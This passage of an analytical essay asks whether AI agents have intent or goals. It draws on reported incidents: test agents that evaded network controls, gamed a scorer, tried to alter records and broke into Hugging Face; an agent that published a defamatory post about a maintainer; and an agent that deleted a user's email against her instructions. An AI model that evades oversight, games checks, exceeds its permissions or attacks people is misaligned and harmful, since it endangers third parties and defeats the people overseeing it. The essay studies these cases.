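Salvaggio wrote *Models Don't Go Rogue* in response to headlines about rogue AI and to retellings such as that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who spoke of secret AI civilizations. Salvaggio rejects the word "rogue" because, he says, OpenAI had turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms, given it tasks with no answer and no way to quit, and left it able to reach the internet.

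The two investigations largely support him, though he overstates each point. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, and it ran the agents without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that its products use. But METR understands that the research model was not "helpful-only" (a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests), and some agents refused to take part. An agent could also quit by submitting an answer, but it had no good reason to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward agents that recognize a broken task or stop safely. The agents needed no special trick to leave notes in the shared service, but they had to exploit flaws in it to reach the internet.

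Salvaggio also applies his point about copies to the incident, saying that the "1,200 agents" were one model run 1,200 times. There were actually two models, but he is right that most of the agents were copies, and this explains some of what METR saw. Agents immediately understood one another's cryptic messages, perhaps because they were instances of the same model working on similar problems. Two of them also seem to have independently invented the same system of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart.

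Copies are weaker evidence than independent agents. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the 700 attackers would count as about ten. So the large number shows how much damage a single tendency can do when a company runs many copies, but it says little about how other models would behave.

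The number of models does not affect whether the agents had goals. A chess program that plays against itself is one program run twice, and each side still tries to win. The copies at OpenAI had different tasks, different information and different amounts of time left, and they sometimes disagreed. Some overwrote others' work. One vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a mail account they had broken into, because that would be social engineering.

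Salvaggio also argues that the agents kept going because training on checkable answers favors words such as "perhaps", which lead to more text, over words such as "nope", which end it. The longer a model writes, on his account, the more likely it is to reach the reward. He says the note that started everything used "perhaps". The early notes that METR and OpenAI quote are simple requests for help without that word, but his account doesn't depend on the note's wording. OpenAI did find that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

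From this he concludes that a model does not reason first and then put its reasoning into words: "The language does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning." He means this as a deflationary point, but it makes intent harder to deny. If the text is the reasoning, then an agent that writes "the scorer will check how I got this" and changes its plan has represented a reason and been guided by it, which is intent in the sense used here. To avoid that conclusion, a deflationist would have to argue that the text played no part in producing the actions.

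Salvaggio's argument is stronger when he writes about the people involved. OpenAI had systems that monitor written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Salvaggio worries that talk of rogue AI hides such decisions. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, also rejects the term, and thinks that people in the industry have frightened themselves with their own talk about AI. But OpenAI could be responsible for the attack whether or not its agents had goals, so Salvaggio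 can make this argument without claiming that they had none.

### Extending the plot

In the Noema essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) and his co-author Nobel Suhendra give the most philosophical of these readings. They argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because a rogue AI is supposed to have general intelligence and yet follow a harmless request to the point of disaster. In their view, general intelligence includes the ability to reconsider whether a plan makes sense when it meets obstacles, so a system that cannot do this has reached the limits of its generality.

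They place language models on the far side of that limit and call them "plot extenders". A plot extender continues a structured course of events that the earlier text set in motion, as a writer might continue someone else's novel, rather than just choosing the next word. But it works only from inside the plot, so it cannot experience the plot as absurd, question it or take responsibility for it. They argue that giving it tools, or even a body, would not by itself change this.

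Much of what happened in July fits the idea that the agents were only extending text. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity elsewhere, but none did. Another agent first wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Then a second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first responded "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, as a character in a story about a team of hackers would.

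Other agents questioned the plot. METR describes one that recognized the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and OpenAI quotes another that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." The agent that vetoed the email plan had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so a single agent could apparently accept one violation and refuse another.

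Archer and Suhendra might reply that these doubts are part of the plot too, since stories about hackers often include one who walks away. But if the same plot can produce both an agent that joins and an agent that refuses, the theory does not predict whether an agent will join or refuse. They would need to say what behavior would show that a language model was doing more than continuing a story.

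An agent's work also differs from a novel because whether a command works doesn't depend on how well it suits the story. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the shared service, which erased a message board that agents had used. By July 8, agents running on the same research model had found a new way to leave messages. When network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, the agent reached it by another route. This behavior is goal-directed by the definition used here.

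Habits learned in training explain some of this. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on. But a habit of looking for ways around obstacles is different from repeating a fixed trick, and the agents cannot have memorized how to exploit some of the flaws they used, because nobody had known about them before.

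One later experiment favors the plot reading. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. When the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This drop is expected if the model is continuing a story, because the new setup changes the story's opening. It is also expected if the model takes its goals and limits from its instructions, so the result does not show that the agents in July lacked a goal. It is evidence against a goal that the model carries into every setting.

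Even if Archer and Suhendra are right about general intelligence, their conclusion is narrower than their title. They describe a contradiction in the idea of an all-powerful system that is fully general yet never questions its orders. A far less powerful and less general system can still break into a company. An agent that treats every setback as a technical problem and never considers whether to continue is much like what people who worry about rogue AI fear. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks.

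### Acting on a false belief

The agents' mistake about the scorer is the most useful evidence in the case. Suppose a woman runs to catch the 8:15 train, which the railway canceled overnight. She runs because she thinks the train leaves at 8:15 and wants to be on it. The real timetable cannot explain her behavior. If her belief were true, an observer could not easily tell whether she was responding to the facts or to her beliefs about them, because both would lead to the same behavior. People usually treat action on a false belief as a sign that someone has beliefs and desires, because responding to the facts would have led to different behavior.

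The same comparison applies to the agents. The table shows what would have helped an agent pass under OpenAI's real scoring and under the scoring the agent expected.

| Situation | Helpful under the real scoring | Helpful under the expected scoring | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can calculate its flag | Submit it | Find a way to make the flag look legitimate | Agents worked on this for days |
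| A new agent arrives | Tell it how to get the flag | Keep it from seeing the flag | Some agents warned newcomers not to look |
| The agent's actions are on record | Ignore the record | Alter the record | At least 20% wrote that they wanted to, and about 7% managed small tests |

In each row, the agents' behavior fits the expected scoring better than the real one.

A false representation alone doesn't show that a system has beliefs. A thermostat above a hot radiator will turn off the boiler while the rest of the room is cold, and we can explain this without saying the thermostat has a mistaken belief. But its error has only one effect, while the agents' error led them to warn newcomers, try to alter records and search another company's servers. These actions have little in common except that each could help an agent pass if the scorer they expected existed.

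A deflationist can describe all this without attributing beliefs to the models. The ExploitGym paper described a check on how an agent obtained the flag, and messages on the board repeated the description. On this account, the models' input contained a false sentence, and they produced text consistent with that input.

That is probably correct about where the idea came from, but the woman at the station may also have got hers from a printed timetable. It is harder to explain why this information had the effect it did. The agents had also read that they should use only the intended flaw. They mostly treated this instruction as something a scorer might enforce, and worked hard to get around it. A deflationist could say the models gave special weight to whatever affected their chance of passing, but a state that does this, and guides action accordingly, is close to a desire in the undemanding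 sense that Grzankowski and colleagues use.

A better deflationary explanation is habit. Training may have taught the models to find out how their work will be graded and to satisfy the grader, and they could follow this routine without representing passing as a goal. OpenAI calls such behavior metagaming and describes this case as a "failed metagame". Researchers could test the explanation by convincing agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents then submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone, their earlier behavior depended on what they believed, but if they carry on as before, it was a routine. METR could not try this on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

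Some events during the incident come close to such a test. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset without warning, and some agents blamed a shortage of memory but dropped that idea after others reported resets with plenty of memory free. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs in the ExploitGym tasks, which would have let the agents swap in easier versions. When other agents looked and found no connection, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. In both cases, new information changed what the agents did, as we would expect if they were acting on beliefs. But the coordinator's record ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of time rather than lost interest.

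The agents tried to hide how they had found the flag, but they wrote openly about this in their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could have read. This openness is harder to interpret. METR suggests that the models may have learned in training that nobody grades their reasoning, in which case the openness would be another effect of a mistaken expectation. It could equally mean that the agents had thought less carefully about concealment than it seems.

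### Risking a task for the group

Many agents took part in experiments that could ruin their chances of passing their own tests, which they should have avoided if they had cared only about passing. Some volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, they could not get the original back. One agent accepted a test that other agents knew might crash it permanently, and its record ends right after the test. Coordinators appointed recruiters to look for agents with little time left and persuade them to volunteer.

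The recruiters' arguments depended on the false belief about scoring. The agents called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would now disqualify it, when in fact it already had what it needed to pass. A recruiter could therefore tell a poisoned agent that it had nothing to lose and could help hundreds of others. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

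A model continuing a story about comrades who give their lives for the group could write much the same messages. One recruiter asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. But the agents also considered what they would lose by the sacrifice. One tried to put off an experiment by two hours because it did not want to waste its remaining time. Another had prepared a test that might have shown the others how the scoring worked. Shortly before submitting, it removed the test because it estimated that one version had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own result. An agent weighing two aims needs to make estimates like these, which the story's plot does not require.

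OpenAI thinks the cooperation carried over from training in which agents work together using an approved tool. If so, the agents may have had a general tendency to help other agents rather than a settled loyalty to this group. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and joined in the hope of finding something interesting to share. In the sample of 100, the AI model classified 44 agents as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Rather than a single hidden plan, a mix of passing the test, helping others and following the crowd seems to have influenced the agents, in proportions that varied from one to the next.

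### How far METR's evidence goes

METR's three researchers could read only a small part of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that this could make the attackers' behavior look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was, and it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied.

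This weakens some findings more than others. Hugging Face noticed the break-in independently, so that finding does not depend on anyone's reading of the transcripts. The message count comes from a copy of the board's contents, and an agent's words are evidence even if a biased model selected them. The agents' motives are less certain, because METR did not have time to check them carefully. Deflationists have good reason to distrust the account of motives in particular, since a language model summarizing the behavior of other language models may describe a coherent purpose where there was none.

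OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR could study events only up to July 13, which left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could answer only seven agreed questions. These did not include how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR states that it disclosed every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

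### What is left of the five claims

The incident does not undermine the claim that these systems feel nothing. When agents found the message board, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Like a chatbot's other reports of feeling, this is weak evidence that it felt anything.

Whether the agents understood anything depends on what "understood" means. They found previously unknown software flaws and combined them into a working attack, which is hard to do without the functional understanding that Lin attributes to current models. The incident isn't evidence for or against embodied or experiential understanding.

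The claim that the agents had no intent holds only if intent means malice or an ambition of the model's own. METR found no sign that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the agents' main aim came from the test. The claim is hard to maintain if intent just means acting for a reason that the system represents. Agents wrote down what they expected the scorer to do and acted accordingly, even though their expectations were wrong. The written reasons may not have guided the actions, however, and only an experiment that changed the reasons could settle this.

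The weakest of the five claims is that the agents were not goal-directed. Over several days and through many kinds of obstacle, they kept working toward the same results, even after OpenAI and Hugging Face had blocked their earlier routes. This is true even if each step was text prediction, the agents were extending a plot, and they were all copies of one model. Their persistence does not show that the model has a lasting goal, and the effect of ChatGPT's standing instructions suggests that much of the behavior depended on the setting.

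OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", contrary to the last claim, that such behavior is no warning about later systems. The deflationary explanations support OpenAI's description, because the causes they involve can all recur. Developers will keep training models to persist and to reach checkable results, and some of the models' tasks will turn out to be impossible. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. The warning applies less directly to OpenAI's products, which have safeguards that these tests lacked.

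## Does harm depend on whether the system meant it?

The break-in at Hugging Face would have done the same damage even if the agents behind it had not been pursuing any goal. This is a common reply to the deflationary readings, and it is largely right about past damage. A smaller incident from February 2026 is a good test of this reply, because people still disagree about whether anyone or anything intended it.

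### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review code that strangers offer to a project. By early 2026, AI tools were producing so many poor contributions that matplotlib required each contribution to have a human behind it who showed that they understood the code. An account called MJ Rathbun then offered a small speed improvement. The code was clearly AI-generated, according to Willison (2026), and the account ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer's files, programs and online services. Shambaugh rejected the contribution.

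The agent responded with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information, and that it presented invented details as facts. The post accused him of prejudice against AI and of trying to protect "his little fiefdom", and blamed the rejection on insecurity. In a second post, the agent included "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned from the quarrel.

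Some readers believed it. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked straight to its blog. Those readers would not have learned from the blog that Shambaugh had written up the improvement himself as a practice task for new programmers, or that matplotlib's maintainers later decided the change was not worth making. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, attributing to Shambaugh quotations that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

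### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, blog often about its work and schedule most of its own tasks. The operator switched it between models from several companies and sent it only short messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional", and left the agent running.

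OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona in a file called SOUL.md and adds the file to the model's input at every turn. The operator published Rathbun's file, which began, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Later lines instructed the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. A section headed "Don't stand down" warned against letting humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The file's only stated rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information.

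Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file was. It contained none of the tricks people use to get past a model's safety training, and no line called for attacking anyone. It did include an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own character description. The misspelled opening looks like a human's work, while other lines read like AI text.

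Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had only posed as an agent. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. The research and writing happened too fast for a person working by hand. The style differed from the operator's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. The agent also apologized within those 59 hours and attacked nobody else, which does not fit an operator out to cause trouble.

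Most of this evidence shows that a machine wrote the text. It is much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because an operator could have typed a one-line request at any point, and no outsider has the agent's full logs. Even the operator's denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* referred to an "alleged AI agent" and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook had come from humans posing as AI.

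A study from the same month gives the doubters some support. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents rarely took the initiative and kept asking for detailed instructions, one of them even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. An unprompted attack on a stranger would have been unusual for them. But Rathbun's operator claims to have told it to manage its own schedule and stop asking, which may have made it more independent than the agents in the study.

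Shambaugh thinks that whether a person ordered the attack "matters less than many are thinking". If someone did, then harassment has become easy and almost untraceable, and one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. If nobody did, then a piece of software attacked a human who was in its way. One of his readers disagreed and called the question very important, because leaving it vague lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a machine's innocent error.

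### Same text, same effects

Shambaugh had a defamatory post to deal with even if the deflationary reading of this case is correct. That reading is a good one. Programmers have long quarreled in public about rejected code, and accusations of gatekeeping are common in these quarrels. If a model is playing a proud programmer who never backs down, and its input shows that a maintainer rejected its code because it is an AI, an accusation of prejudice is a likely continuation. Another of Shambaugh's readers passed on a friend's description of such models as "simple, reactive mimicry programs" with no feelings to hurt.

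The reply to the deflationary reading generalizes from cases like this:

1. When a language model has tools, a surrounding program turns its text into actions, such as publishing a post or deleting a file.
2. That program responds only to the text. It runs the same command whether the text expresses an intent, imitates one or results from an unlucky draw.
3. So the same text has the same effects in each case.
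4. So showing that the text was only a prediction does not make the harm any smaller.

There is little disagreement on the first step. Shapira and colleagues write that agents "do not merely describe actions, they perform them". They catalog the damage their agents did but make no claims about inner experience or intent. Even Salvaggio grants that text that runs code is an action, whether or not it was intended.

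An AI agent can do harm with no apparent motive. *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting messages in bulk from the inbox of its user, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The harm can be explained without supposing that the agent wanted the messages gone. The blogger Theahura, in a passage about Moltbook reproduced by *Tech Things*, made the general point by joking that the most likely tokens after "enter the nuclear codes:" are the nuclear codes. That is true only of a model that has the codes in its training data or input, but many agents do have their owners' passwords.

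Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chatbots as role-playing, made the same reply in 2023. They find it somewhat reassuring that a chatbot has no survival instinct of its own, but warn against taking much comfort from this. They write that a chatbot playing a character with such an instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. If it persuades a user to send money to a real bank account, learning that it was only playing a role will be little consolation to the user.

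The comparison with a threatened person is loose because the harm a chatbot can do depends on what it has access to, and Sydney could only write text. But if the chatbot's role comes from stories about machines that turn on people, as proponents of the text-prediction explanation think, the worry is greater, because a model with tools may act out such a story.

The reply also fits Salvaggio's view that attention should stay on the people who design and deploy the model. He writes that designers do not control every output, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which a model may act. If harm does not require intent, nobody has to settle what the model intended before asking who connected it to an email account. This seems right as a way of finding out what went wrong, though legal responsibility is a separate matter.

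The third step needs a qualification for harm that reaches people through what they believe, though not for harm such as deleted files or stolen data. Shambaugh wrote that he knew from the start that an AI agent had written the 1,100-word post, so he did not take it as the work of an obsessive human who might wish him physical harm. The same post from a human stranger would have given him reason to worry about his safety. The harm done by a threat or an insult partly depends on who the victim thinks is behind it, whether or not the victim is right. Someone who mistakes an agent for a stalker will be as frightened as if it were one, and an employer who finds the post in a search may never wonder who wrote it.

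One commenter told Shambaugh that he was fighting with a piece of software and that "There is NO ONE THERE". Another replied that this was the point, since the damage could be real with nobody behind it. They agree about the facts. The second commenter's argument gives no reason to credit a language model with goals, so a deflationist can accept all of it. It only rules out using the deflationary reading to dismiss an incident.

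### Agency without an inner life

If intent does not mark out the systems that cause harm, something else has to, at least for people who want to anticipate harm before it happens. The account by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, is explicitly not about consciousness or moral agency. They decline to divide systems into agents and non-agents, and list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

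- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

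For example, someone using a search engine to review the research on a subject has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary. With a more agentic system, they would only have to name the subject, and they might not be able to say which papers matter.

An observer can judge all four characteristics from outside the system. The Gemini reply to the student in Michigan scores low on directness of impact, because it could affect the world only through the person reading it. MJ Rathbun scores high on underspecification, because its task was to find and fix bugs and the operator left the responses to the agent. It also scores high on directness, if the operator really published without reading. It made its own schedule, which involved some long-term planning. Its goal-directedness is doubtful, for reasons given below. A factory robot can work for weeks without an operator and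 still have no agency by the standards of Chan and colleagues, because it stays within narrow limits and affects only the product it is making.

A system whose objective is prediction can still cause harm. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work on simple predictive algorithms, such as those that recommend articles or videos. Depending on how developers train it, such an algorithm can end up shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, since a reader who has become interested only in football, for example, is easy to predict.

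Some writers on technology and society call AI agency a myth that hides the people who design and fund these systems and label their data. Chan and colleagues strongly agree that these people are hidden but reach the opposite conclusion about agency. They argue that if we assume a system cannot have agency, we will never notice when we are handing ours over to it. They also insist that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility away from humans. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which documents agentic systems, has since adopted their four characteristics because no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. It found that only 19.4% of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy.

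But the phrase "acts as if" in the third characteristic is vague. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe acts as if someone had designed it to reduce the flow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate a stricter test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

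Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing right now gives it a 30% chance and choosing left a 70% chance. A mouse that wants cheese, and has found out about the ice, will choose left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have behaved identically until that moment.

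The mouse must have found out about the change, because a system that carries on as before may have no goal, or it may not know that anything has changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate changes that a system can learn about before it settles on a way of behaving from changes that come too late for it to adapt.

Their test excludes some things that people call agents. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would have produced different behavior in a different environment, but the finished network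 is frozen. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which strongly supports Salvaggio's advice to look at the designers.

A language model is a harder case. Its weights are frozen too, but it reads about its surroundings while it works, as the maze agent did when it met a locked door and went for the key. This could be called adapting, or it could be described as a fixed rule for turning text into actions receiving new text. Under either description, the agent does something else when its usual action stops working, so the choice of words makes little difference to someone who has to predict what it will do next.

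For MJ Rathbun, the test is whether the agent would have published the attack if a blog post could not have affected whether its code was accepted. Nobody tried this, and the evidence is mixed. The agent posted the link in the discussion of the rejected code, where it might pressure Shambaugh. But its operator had told it to blog often about whatever it was working on, so it might have written about the rejection anyway. It apologized after the attack went badly, which might have been a change of tactics or just a response to being told "you should act more professional."

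### When one route is blocked

The argument that harm doesn't depend on intent rests on comparing cases in which the text is the same. It doesn't settle what the system will write later, or after someone has tried to fix it, and the cause of the behavior matters a great deal for predicting that.

In an invented example, a company has two agents that copy the day's records to a backup disk every night. They must never remove the protected backups already on the disk, but each does so on 40 of 1,000 nights. The first agent does it by accident, because it sometimes mixes up folder names. The second does it when the disk is too full for the new copy, because removing old backups lets it finish the job. Both do the same damage. Each uses the delete command on 24 of the 40 nights, overwrites the backups on 8, and on the other 8 moves them to a temporary folder that empties itself.

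The company now blocks the delete command for protected files. When the first agent mixes up folder names and tries to delete a backup, it gets an error message and goes on with its work, so those 24 failures disappear. When the second agent gets the error, the disk is still full. If it finds another way to make room three times out of four, 18 of the 24 failures return, half by overwriting and half by moving. Later the company blocks overwriting as well.

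| Nights with lost backups, per 1,000 | Agent that slips | Agent that makes room |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 40 | 40 |
| Delete command blocked | 16 | 34 |
| Overwriting also blocked | 8 | about 30 |

If f is the failure rate before the repair, b is the rate of failures by the blocked route, and s is the share of those that come back by another route, the new rate is

f_new = f − b(1 − s)

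For the agent that slips, s is 0 and the repair removes everything that went through the blocked route. For the other agent, s is 0.75 and the repair removes a quarter of what went through that route. The repair is therefore four times as effective for the agent that slips, although it had looked equally good for both.

The company can also use the formula in reverse. If blocking a route that accounted for 24 of 40 failures reduces the total only to 34, then s is 1 − 6/24, or 0.75. The company can calculate this without any opinion about whether the agent has a mind. It does need data from enough nights, because after 100 nights it should expect one or two failures from one agent and three or four from the other, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

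The two agents' expected losses differ even if nobody repairs either agent. Suppose the disk was too full on 50 of the 1,000 nights, and the second agent removed old backups on 40 of those 50. If the company's records grow until the disk is too full on 200 nights in 1,000, the second agent will lose backups on about 160 nights, provided it behaves as before. The first agent will still lose them on about 40. Someone using the earlier safety record would predict the losses fairly well for the agent that slips, but would greatly underestimate them for the agent that deletes backups to make room.

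The agent with an aim is not worse in every respect. A bigger disk would eliminate its failures but would not help the agent that mixes up folders. An accepted way to report that the job could not be done would also eliminate them, if the agent used it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) similarly attributes specification gaming, in which a system completes its task by a route nobody wanted, to how people specified the task rather than to the learning algorithm. If that is the cause, the remedy is to specify the task better, since blocking the unwanted routes one by one leaves the cause in place.

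A high value of s does not establish intent in the sense used here. An agent might have learned in training to try three standard ways of freeing disk space in turn, without representing why it switches. Such an agent should get stuck once the company has blocked all three, whereas one that works out its own methods might not. The surrounding software can also raise s by restarting an agent after every error until something works. The company is therefore measuring how goal-directed the agent and its software are together, which is usually what it needs to know to choose a repair.

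*Agents of Chaos* contains a failure of each kind. An agent assigned to answer its owner's email kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had given it a stopping condition. Shapira and colleagues first told it to devise a way to track its replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages. No goal was driving the repeat replies, so an ordinary restriction was a sensible remedy.

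The other failure involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner gave it a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and proposed what it called a "nuclear" option, resetting its email program. After the researcher had approved this twice, Ash did it and lost access to its mail, without making sure that the secret was gone. The missing tool led to a more destructive action than deleting the email. Much of the pressure came from the researcher, though, and Ash might have given up if she had not kept asking after it offered half-hearted solutions.

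### What would have stopped MJ Rathbun

The right repair depends on what caused the attack on Shambaugh. If the operator ordered it, editing the persona file would achieve little, because the operator could order another. If the operator wrote a combative file and neglected the agent, a milder file might have been enough. If the agent made the file combative through its own edits, the operator should have prevented it from changing the file, or at least reviewed the changes. Switching to a safer model might help in the last two cases, but the operator was already switching between several companies' models, and nobody has established which one wrote the post.

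Shambaugh wrote that the exact scenario does not matter, and that the degree of autonomy is interesting for safety researchers but does not change what the attack means for everyone else. Yet in his reply to the operator, which *Tech Things* quotes, he called minimally prompted behavior "a worse scenario than someone intentionally steering the agent". The two statements are compatible. The attack did him the same damage in either case, and either way, people could easily get such posts on purpose, since an agent that can drift into writing one can also be told to. But an operator who gives orders is a danger only when he gives them, whereas if the agent drifted into the attack, any neglected agent with a similar file could do the same to the next maintainer who turns down its code.

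Some precautions work whatever caused the misbehavior. A reader who was building a rival agent told Shambaugh that on his system the post would have waited in a queue until the operator approved it. Such a check would catch an unlucky sample, a persona that had drifted, or a deliberate campaign by the agent. It would not stop an operator who wanted the attack or who approved everything unread. Someone who writes "you respond, dont ask me" might well do the latter. The check also has to be enforced by the surrounding software. Yue's agent was instructed to ask first, but the instruction was only text for the model.

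An agent's goals still affect how strong a check of this kind has to be. A queue that catches careless posts may be adequate for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, but an agent that is trying to get something published may find another account to post from, much as the agents in the OpenAI tests found another way out when network controls stopped them. The developer has to know which kind of agent it is dealing with before relying on the queue.

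In November 2026, nine months after the attack, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents that harass people. Matias (2026) expects both unintentional and directed harassment to become more common. A collection of the attacks alone would show how much harm agents do, but to help people prevent further attacks, it would also need to record what each agent did after someone blocked it.

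## How does the law treat harm from a system that has no intent?

If people had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, they would probably have committed a felony, as the historian Jill Lepore (2026) points out in *Is A.I. Above the Law?*, a New Yorker essay. She concludes that the legal system isn't ready for machines that act on their own. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect the problem to grow as agents become able to do more things that would be illegal for a human. They want developers to design agents that obey the law.

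The gap Lepore describes is easiest to see in criminal law, where most serious offenses require a guilty mind. Civil law, under which victims can sue for money and states for court orders, often doesn't require one.

### Whose intent matters

A criminal offense usually requires a forbidden act and a state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Prosecutors have to prove that the person they charge had that intent, and they cannot charge a program.

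Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person would have done, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The victim does not have to prove that the defendant meant any harm, and good intentions are not a defense.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is liable no matter how well it inspected its bottles. The rule is less strict when the defect is in the design. Many American courts then weigh the risks of the design against its benefits, and the victim may have to show that a safer design was feasible.

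An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their job, even if it chose and supervised them well. The employee's intent can still matter. Some wrongs, such as fraud, require intent, and in many American states an act does not count as part of the job if the employee did it purely for their own purposes. If a delivery driver hits someone on his route, his employer pays, but perhaps not if he had taken the van to another town to visit a friend.

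| Kind of rule | Does liability depend on intent? | Whose intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking offense | Yes | The person charged |
| Negligence | No, it depends on reasonable care | – |
| Strict product liability | No, it depends on a defect | – |
| Employer's liability | Sometimes | The employee |

An AI agent does not fit the last row well. American agency law has treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so there is no employee whose purposes a court could examine.

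### One break-in under three rules

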